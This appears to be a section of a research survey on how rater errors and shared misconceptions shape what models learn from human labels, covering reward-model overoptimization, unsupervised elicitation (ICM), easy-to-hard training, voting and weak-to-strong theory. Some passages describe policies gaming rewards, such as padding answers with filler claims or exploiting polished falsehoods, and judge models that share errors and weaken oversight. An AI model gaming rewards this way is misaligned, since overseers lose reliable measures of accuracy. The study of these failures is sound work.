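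In one of the paper's examples, two versions of a model were asked whether you should leave cookies for Santa. Both said yes and called it a nice tradition, but the trained version added that it shows kindness and asked who doesn't love a warm cookie. The gold reward model scored the trained version's reply 7.66 and the plainer one 1.28, so a higher score can reflect added warmth, which may improve a reply but doesn't make it more accurate.

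The result could still be useful evidence about noise in human labels. In one pair from the dataset, both answers are "You're welcome", so the human preference between them carries no information. The weak model's confidence on that pair was close to zero, so selecting by confidence would remove it. The main comparison therefore changes both who labelled the pairs and which pairs the policy trained on. Training on human labels for the same selected pairs would separate the two effects.

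The filter would keep labels that reflect a shared misconception, though, if the weak model had learned to be confident that people prefer it.

Afzali and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare answers. In this test, a version of the method that uses all the weak labels but gives confident ones more weight had a win rate on average 4.7% above the best alternative. Because GPT-4 is a separate judge, the gains are less likely to depend on one reward model's biases. But for the chat data, the researchers asked it which answer was more helpful and harmless, without mentioning truth. Testing the same policies on factual questions with verified answers would show whether the weak labels had made them more accurate.

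A milder form of this circularity can affect checks on the raters. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select the hidden test questions that check whether raters are paying attention. If the reward model were confidently wrong about one of those questions, a careful rater who answered correctly would seem inattentive.

### Choosing the best of many answers

A reward model could agree with sound gold labels more often than its raters do on the same pairs and still make a policy less accurate, because the policy shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highest. The simplest example is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

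Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 38% are ordinary wrong answers and 2% are polished falsehoods. The reward model always ranks correct answers above ordinary wrong ones but below polished falsehoods. One in 20 wrong answers is polished, so when the reward model compares a correct answer with a wrong one, it prefers the correct answer 95% of the time. Suppose its raters do so 80% of the time.

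Best-of-n selection gives a correct answer only if the n answers include a correct one and no polished falsehoods. The probability of this is

0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 32 | 52% |

Accuracy rises at first because the reward model rejects ordinary mistakes. As n grows, the answers are more likely to include a polished falsehood, which the reward model always chooses. With 32 answers, selection lowers accuracy overall, even though the reward model is right on 95% of pairs. The raters' lower accuracy could be less damaging if their errors were random, because no single kind of falsehood would be chosen every time.

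A misconception can have the same effect. If the policy gives the superstition about mirrors only 5% of the time, a set of 32 answers has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of including it at least once. A reward model that has learned to score the superstition above other answers will then pick it, so a rare mistake becomes the usual answer.

PPE tests for such declines by letting each reward model choose from up to 32 answers. Frick and colleagues note that this much selection shifts a model's answers about as much as typical reinforcement learning does. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's average score across the five benchmarks peaked at 56.5% but fell to 46.2% when it chose from all 32 answers. The score of Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate reward model on pairs, fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%.

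Every reward model finished below its peak, but small drops are weak evidence of a decline, since a curve's highest point can't be lower than its end. The larger drops are stronger evidence. The averages don't show how much accuracy fell on the knowledge questions alone, because they also include programming, where the researchers found that many reward models declined.

Training can cause a further problem because the policy begins to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Afzali and colleagues saw this when they used their weak model to judge a policy's new answers during training, instead of labelling a fixed set in advance. On summaries of Reddit posts, gold reward accuracy was 46.2%, meaning the gold reward model scored the starting policy's answers higher more often than not. With a dedicated reward model as the judge, the figure was 66.9%. Gold reward accuracy is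 a poor measure of truth, but it is good enough to show that the weak model could no longer judge reliably once it moved from the fixed pairs to new answers.

Rewards designed for factual accuracy have similar weaknesses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several of these methods and found that the rewards often depended on length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that benchmarks measure. One reward increased with the number of filler claims in an answer, so a policy could raise its score by padding its answers. Another gave higher scores to the original model's answers than to those of the model trained with the same method. Developers can catch such failures by checking the policy's answers against gold labels throughout training, since the reward may keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

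## Training without human labels, or only on easy questions

A model that improves after training on raters' labels might have improved just as much without them. Training the same model on the same questions without human labels tests this better than a comparison with the untrained baseline, because part of the gain over the baseline may come from learning how to respond. If the model does equally well without the labels, its accuracy can't be attributed to them. People still influence such an experiment, since they chose the questions and wrote the prompt and most of the pretraining text.

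### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for training a model without human labels. A pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the combination of labels that fits together best. The model then learns from those labels, either through further training or by seeing them as examples in its prompt.

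Each combination of labels gets a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − inconsistency

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. Inconsistency is the number of contradictions between labels under a simple rule, such as "two different answers to the same problem can't both be true". The weight α sets the balance between mutual predictability and inconsistency.

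Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims that form two contradictory pairs. Superstitions can be arranged in the same way:

1. Breaking a mirror brings bad luck.
2. Breaking a mirror has no effect on your luck.
3. Walking under a ladder brings bad luck.
4. Walking under a ladder has no effect on your luck.

The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each hidden label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
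|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true (the facts) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false (the folklore) | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true (a mixture) | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The mixture scores badly because its labels for mirrors poorly predict its labels for ladders. Labelling everything true is the most predictable pattern, and only the penalty for contradictions keeps it from scoring highest.

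Four claims have just 16 possible combinations of labels, but a realistic dataset has far too many to try, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
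4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept at the start and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. This lets the search revise early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

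Step 3 is necessary because the penalty alone is too weak. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and at that weight "everything is true" would have the highest score in the table above.

### Where the experiments compared human labels

The paper's abstract reports that ICM matches gold labels and outperforms crowdsourced human labels on a group of three tasks, but the researchers didn't compare ICM with both kinds of label on every task.

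| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | Gold only | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | Gold only | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | Human | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Blog posts: which of two did a man write? | Gold | 80.5% | 79.7% |

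TruthfulQA was the only task about misconceptions, and nobody trained a model for it on labels from people who might hold those misconceptions. The result shows that the model could do nearly as well without gold labels as with them, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done if trained on raters' labels.

On Alpaca, the researchers did train the comparison model on human labels, with one person's judgment per pair, but the test answers were majority votes among four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead therefore means it predicted majority preferences better than that model did. It doesn't show that ICM was more factually accurate.

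The blog task provides the clearest comparison with people, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. As described earlier, the annotators got 60% right and their labels did not elicit the model's full ability, so the 80% it reached with ICM can't be attributed to those labels.

It also isn't clear that ICM contributed much. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the untrained model already scored about 75% on this task, roughly 10 points more than in the original experiment, perhaps because of differences in the prompt. Gold labels raised the score only to about 78%, so the model had most of its advantage over the annotators before any training.

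### Random labels as a further control

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a cruder control on the other three tasks, putting a few examples in the model's prompt and labelling them at random, half true and half false. This recovered 53% to 93% of the difference between the untrained model and the same model with many gold-labelled examples.

Random labels contain no judgment, so an improvement of this size after training on raters' labels would not show that the raters knew anything. The examples may improve accuracy just by making the task clearer. On Alpaca, the result with random labels was within a point of the result with gold labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with gold labels, so correct labels helped there.

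A simple method called bootstrapping removed much of the remaining difference. It uses the model's answers to one batch of questions as the examples for the next. Combined with a rule against contradictions, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning.

These figures come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 more points, while the methods without labels mostly gained nothing or fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, which no method of eliciting existing knowledge can replace.

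They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Without gold labels to measure accuracy, someone running the search wouldn't have known when to stop it.

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem because its consistency rule used the gold labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. Suppose the false answers about a broken mirror include "you will turn into a frog" and "you will have seven years of bad luck". Once the model rejects the first answer, the rule makes it reject the second too, even if it would have accepted the second on its own. This leak of gold-label information may explain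 only part of the 90.9%, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But it weakens the only ICM result that concerns common misconceptions.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also applied a faster version of ICM to a commercial model. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

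A third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, then scored both assistants' replies. The two assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This shows that human labels were largely unnecessary for an assistant to score well with another reward model. It doesn't show that the assistants were equally truthful, because no one checked their replies against gold labels.

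The reward models were also scored on the original RewardBench. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM version averaged 79%, less than the version trained on the same number of human labels. On two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the human-labelled version reached 66%. Good human labels can therefore add something a model doesn't supply by itself. The comparison that most favoured ICM also used far fewer human labels than ICM labels. With Sonnet, ICM labels for 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 6 points.

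### When the labels fit the wrong concept

ICM can only find concepts that the model already picks up readily. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgment of a poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. A few labels from that person would have taught the model this preference, which is a reason to keep using human raters for matters of taste.

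A more worrying failure occurs when the data contain a concept that is easier to find than the truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test for this in bootstrapping and several kinds of probe, but not in ICM itself. The probes search inside the model for a feature that has opposite values for a statement and its denial.

In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added a line saying that a professor agreed with one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

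Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact whose accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better, except for one group of methods that combined many probes.

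Results also depended on the mix of training examples. Canavan and colleagues asked models to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and measured the AUC, here the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

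On GSM8K, unbalanced data had a less predictable effect. Training only on correct solutions made two of the unsupervised probes significantly worse, but training only on incorrect ones left them as good as before or better. A developer who doesn't know which solutions are correct can't tell how balanced the training set is.

The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgments, which have no correct answer, the methods were often about as confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples, helped in some tests but not reliably.

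### Why the concept could be a human belief

The results with the professor and with political leaning suggest how ICM might settle on what people believe instead of what is true. Labels that follow common belief can satisfy both parts of ICM's score. People who think that broken mirrors bring bad luck often think the same of ladders, so each label helps to predict the others, and the labels don't contradict one another. In the four-claim example, the factual labels scored higher only because of the probabilities invented for it. If the model had given the folklore labels a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.60, they would have scored −0.21, higher than the −0.42 for the factual labels.

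Which labelling wins depends on pretraining, a point that Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop mathematically. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that the model gives to the whole set, taking the answers one after another:

coherence = log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2 | answer 1) + log P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

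ICM's mutual predictability is a close variant that conditions each label on all the others, not only on earlier ones. A coherent set of labels takes fewer bits to describe, so seeking coherence means preferring simple explanations. The researchers prove a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when the model's predictions are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They stress that this worst-case guarantee doesn't show that coherence works better than other methods in practice.

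The bound helps little with misconceptions if the pretraining text reflects what people believe better than it reflects the truth. More searching won't fix that and could make the problem worse. When Qiu and colleagues applied their version of the method to GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but part of that difference is luck, and a developer would need gold labels to identify the best round.

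Another argument is that coherence favours the truth. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, along with deceptive solutions that were wrong but convincing. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did. The researchers' explanation is that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with other work on the same subject.

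That reasoning applies best to isolated lies. People who believe a popular misconception have written a lot of text that reflects it, and they have had time to make the details consistent. Canavan's and Shrivastava's groups both warn that such beliefs could mislead these methods, but neither group tested one directly.

### Training on questions that raters get right

A developer could train a model only on questions easy enough for people to label accurately, in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly.

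In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model answers hard questions after training on easy ones. They used school science, university-level science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia and GSM8K, and defined "easy" in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They gave Llama-2-70B either easy or hard examples with gold labels, then tested it on hard questions. The easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement over the untrained baseline that the hard examples produced. On university-level questions, 8th-grade science examples produced 74% of that improvement and 3rd-grade examples produced 57%.

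When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model even did better on hard questions after training on the easy set than after training on the hard set. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples encourage a model to give true answers in general, drawing on knowledge it already has. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the hard questions and their answers during pretraining.

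Burns and colleagues had less success with chess. Models trained only on puzzles that people find easy improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest ones they were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well after training on easy examples alone.

A model may also learn to judge answers to hard questions before it can produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the three easier levels of a competition mathematics benchmark and used them to score solutions at all five. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on the full test when a reward model was used to choose among 1,024 solutions. A majority vote over 256 solutions, without a reward model, gave at most 46.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with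 such rewards reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the best model of that size trained to imitate solutions from every level.

This success may not carry over to factual questions. Hard mathematics solutions often use steps similar to those in easy ones, so a reward model trained on easy problems can check hard ones too. But knowing what happens when a mirror breaks doesn't help anyone check a claim about a rare disease. For factual questions, labels on easy examples can only encourage the model to report what it has already learned.

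Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached more cautious conclusions in a later paper, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had performed on them. They then divided each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up less accurate than before training.

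Two things may explain why these findings seem to conflict. First, Kordi and colleagues found that what people consider difficult has little to do with what models find difficult. On one benchmark, questions with longer answers were, if anything, slightly easier for models (a correlation of −0.28). A set of questions that are easy for people may therefore cover a wide range of difficulty for a model, which would make it better training data than a set that is uniformly easy for models. Second, Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so training may have had less ability left to draw out.

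### Can raters tell which questions are easy?

In most of these experiments, gold labels guaranteed that the easy answers were correct. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that human supervision is of high quality on easy tasks. A developer without gold labels has to decide which questions raters can handle. The obvious signs are that raters feel sure and agree with one another, but raters who share a misconception also feel sure and agree.

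Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people's confidence on general-knowledge questions seems to follow how common an answer is rather than whether it is correct. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy on questions most people answered correctly, but with lower accuracy on questions most people got wrong. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports the same reversal across 16 experiments with two-option questions.

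On questions that mislead most people, group discussion makes the wrong answer more common and increases people's confidence in it, according to Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*.

Choosing questions by agreement could therefore increase the share of wrong labels in a training set. Suppose the raters' majority is right on 950 of 1,000 questions and wrong on the other 50, which involve common misconceptions. A developer keeps only the questions on which at least 90% of raters agree, leaving 500 of the 950 and 40 of the 50. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 7.4%. An expert who checked a random 100 of the 540 "easy" labels would find about seven errors on average.

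## How the pattern of rater errors affects what the model learns

What a model learns depends on the kinds of errors in its training labels as well as the share of labels that are wrong. Two equally accurate sets of labels can produce very different models, because training tends to remove some kinds of error and reproduce others.

### When a majority vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose five raters answer a two-option question independently, each with the same probability p of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has the probability

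10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, but if p is 0.3, it is right only 16.3% of the time. Voting strengthens the raters' tendency to be right or wrong, and with more raters the two figures approach 100% and 0%.

The effect of voting on a whole test therefore depends on how the errors are spread across the questions. Each rater below is right 60% of the time on average.

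| Chance that a rater is right | One rater | Majority of five | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 68.3% | 100% |
| 0.9 on half of the questions, 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 57.7% | 50% |
| 1 on 60% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row, voting makes the labels worse. It removes nearly all the errors on the easy half, but it adds even more on the misleading half.

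As described earlier, a model that gives its most probable answer in effect takes a vote among its sources. Abreu and colleagues tested the favourable case, in which the sources' errors are random, by training GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right. The model got over 80% right when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled from its probabilities. The true answer was still the most common because the wrong ones were spread over many possibilities. If there were only two options, experts with 20% accuracy would make the false answer more common.

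Whether rater errors are independent matters more than how many raters there are. *Transcendence* proves that a model can outperform a single rater who knows every answer but sometimes picks one at random.

### Panels of models

Developers who use models as raters might hope that models from different companies make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

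effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges of the same accuracy, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

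By the same formula, samples of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. But the gold label for each question was the majority answer of 100 people, so an error that most people share counted as correct, and these figures can't reflect it.

Forecasting questions avoid this problem because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 such questions, and cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 to be usual for human forecasters. People's errors do seem more varied than models' on average, but these figures don't show how varied people's errors are on questions about popular misconceptions.

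Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

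### Artificial errors at a fixed error rate

The weak supervisors in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues made whatever errors small models happen to make. In an appendix, the researchers created the errors themselves so that they could change the pattern of errors without changing how many there were.

The researchers ran the science questions in SciQ through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The weak supervisor was a simple linear classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student was the same kind of classifier but used the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring everything after the first part. The supervisor learned from 10,000 examples with gold labels and then labelled 13,000 more for the student.

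| Errors in the student's training labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own errors, which the student can reproduce | Student little better than the supervisor |
| Random errors, with the same label accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's own errors, plus random ones | Student about as accurate as the supervisor was before the random errors |

The last row is probably the closest to human labelling, where raters make careless slips and also hold mistaken beliefs. The student removed the random errors but corrected almost none of the supervisor's systematic ones. A developer would still see a model that was clearly more accurate than its labels.

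A small calculation shows why the pattern matters so much. Suppose 300 of 1,000 two-option training questions have the wrong label. In one version the 300 are chosen at random, and in the other they are the 300 longest questions. Compare how many labels two simple rules would match:

| Rule | Labels matched, random errors | Labels matched, errors on the longest questions | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
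| Give the true answer | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| Give the true answer, except on the 300 longest questions | about 580 | 1,000 | 70% |

Both sets of labels are 70% accurate. When the errors are random, the rule that best fits the labels always gives the correct answer, but when the errors depend on length, the best-fitting rule reproduces every error.

Burns and colleagues ran this comparison on several of their language datasets, training whole models instead of simple classifiers. They started from the gold labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak supervisor's error rate. Depending on the version, they flipped:

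- random labels
- the labels of the longest prompts
- the labels of the shortest prompts
- the labels that the strong ceiling model was least sure about
- the labels that the strong ceiling model was most confidently right about

The students' accuracy varied widely between versions. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied a real weak supervisor's errors.

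Flipping the labels that the strong model is most confidently right about most resembles a popular misconception that the model could already identify as false. If a model was trained on many explanations that broken mirrors are harmless, raters who believe they bring bad luck will mislabel answers that the model would confidently judge correctly. Unlike these artificial patterns, real misconceptions also appear in pretraining text, so the model may already be able to predict them.

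The researchers added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the model thought, so that the student could match its training labels just by reading them. Average PGR on the same tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which favours answers the student already leans towards, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

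This test is extreme, but ordinary questions sometimes reveal what the person asking believes. If someone asks "How long will my bad luck last after breaking a mirror?", it is easy to predict the label that a rater with the same belief would give.

### Why disagreement with a supervisor can measure improvement

Mathematical work on simplified models helps explain these results. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

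student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

All three quantities are average squared differences. The student's error is measured between its answers and the truth, and the disagreement, which the paper calls misfit, is measured between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 18 and the disagreement is 9, the student's error is at most 9.

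The theorem assumes that:

- The answers are numbers, and the student minimizes squared error against the supervisor's labels.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of two functions in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer.
- The set includes the true function.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's, as it would with unlimited data.

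The proof treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as three points. The truth is in the convex set, and the student is the point of that set nearest to the supervisor. The angle at the student, between the lines to the truth and to the supervisor, must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving towards the truth. In such a triangle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The longest side here joins the supervisor to the truth, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the disagreement.

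For example, suppose tickets cost $10 each and the task is to give the total price of one to four tickets. The student can learn any straight-line relation between the number of tickets and the price. It is trained only on labels from one of four supervisors, not on the true prices.

| Supervisor's labels, in dollars | Supervisor's error | Prices the student learns | Disagreement | Student's error |
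|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 17, 27, 43 (scattered errors) | 9 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 9 | 0 |
| 13, 23, 33, 43 (belief in a $3 booking fee) | 9 | 13, 23, 33, 43 | 0 | 9 |
| 16, 20, 30, 46 (both) | 18 | 13, 23, 33, 43 | 9 | 9 |
| 16, 14, 24, 46 (larger scattered errors) | 36 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 36 | 0 |

The labels in the top two rows are equally accurate, but the student trained on scattered errors learns the true prices, while the one trained on the imaginary fee learns the fee. A straight line can fit the fee perfectly but not the scattered errors. The second student's predictions therefore always match its supervisor's labels and are no more accurate than those labels.

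Disagreement with the supervisor is a sign of improvement only if the student can express the truth. A student that could only give the same price for every order would learn $25 from the labels in the top row. Its disagreement with the supervisor would be 134, but its error would be 125, far above the supervisor's 9.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms that account for limited data and for a student that can only come close to the truth. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's gain over its supervisor was close to how much the two disagreed. This is useful because a developer can measure disagreement without gold labels. But the experiments don't show that the same holds for a large language model trained on people's misconceptions.

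There is some reason to doubt that the theorem applies to large language models, because its student improves by being unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A large language model can fit far more patterns than a straight line can, and one of those patterns may be what most people believe.

### A less accurate supervisor can be the better teacher

The supervisor in the bottom row of the ticket example has four times the error of the one who believes in the fee, yet its student learns the true prices. This effect explains Li and Cai's finding, described earlier, that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student learns. Their November 2026 analysis also assumes squared error and a linear student. In one of their synthetic experiments, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34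 when they had more structure.

The usual way to combine several supervisors is to give the most accurate ones the most weight. Li and Cai prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the lowest error the student could reach. Weighting by accuracy can nearly discard a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out, and rely instead on one whose smaller errors the student will learn.

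Adding more questions without gold labels can't solve the problem. Labels of 13, 23, 33 and 43 dollars could come from a mistaken supervisor or from a correct one in a world where the fee is real. Li and Cai construct two such worlds, each with the same two supervisors giving the same labels. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Any method of telling these cases apart without gold labels will be wrong at least half of the time in one of the two worlds.

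A small number of gold labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. In their model, the number needed depends on how many ways the candidate students still differ. This is at most the number of supervisors minus one, however many features the student uses, which is encouraging for a developer who can verify only a few answers. But if every supervisor wrongly believes in the same booking fee, no weighting of their labels will remove the error, and the developer would have to correct the labels directly.

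### Similar errors in language models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a related effect in real language models. They measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

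One experiment paired four supervisor models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three student models (7 to 9 billion) and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study, using the confidence loss. The students gained less on tasks where they had been more similar to their supervisor before training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation fell to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. The experiment did not change similarity directly, so we can't conclude that similarity caused the smaller gains.

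| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

The corresponding PGR is 46%, and recovery over the untrained baseline is 66%. The supervisors here, unlike those in the OLMo experiments described earlier, were more accurate than the untrained students, so their labels could show the students what the task was and also supply answers they lacked.

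Goel and colleagues broke down the results by question. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling model (the same model as the student, but trained on gold labels) was right, students gave the right answer 71.9% of the time and the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1%. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of it.

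Similarity also affects models that judge answers. All nine judges tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, judging without gold answers, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge like this, used as a rater, would tend to reward a policy for the errors they share.

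Replacing weak raters with stronger models may not make errors more diverse. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other collections of results.

### Errors that follow a misleading clue

Some errors are systematic because a supervisor relies on a clue that usually works. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize water birds by the water behind them and then mislabel a duck photographed in a forest. This is a spurious correlation, because the background often matches the type of bird but doesn't determine it.

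*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how such clues affect a student. Its theory concerns a form of linear regression, and its experiments use image models, not language models. The key quantities are the share of exceptions (such as the duck in the forest) in the supervisor's training data and their share in the data it labels for the student.

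When the two shares are equal, the theory predicts that the student will outperform its supervisor if it gets enough labels. As the shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.

The experiments on four image datasets mostly followed this prediction. Giving the supervisor more exceptions to label increased the student's gain when the supervisor had been trained on balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had been trained on few exceptions. The reduction makes sense if the supervisor relies on the background, because it will mislabel many of the added exceptions in the same way, and the student will be trained on that mistake more often.

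The same could happen with human raters. A developer worried about misconceptions might add many questions about them to the training set. If the raters hold those misconceptions, the extra questions would mainly add wrong labels that follow the same pattern. The result from bird pictures can't show how large this effect would be with human raters, but it is a reason to check their answers before adding the questions.

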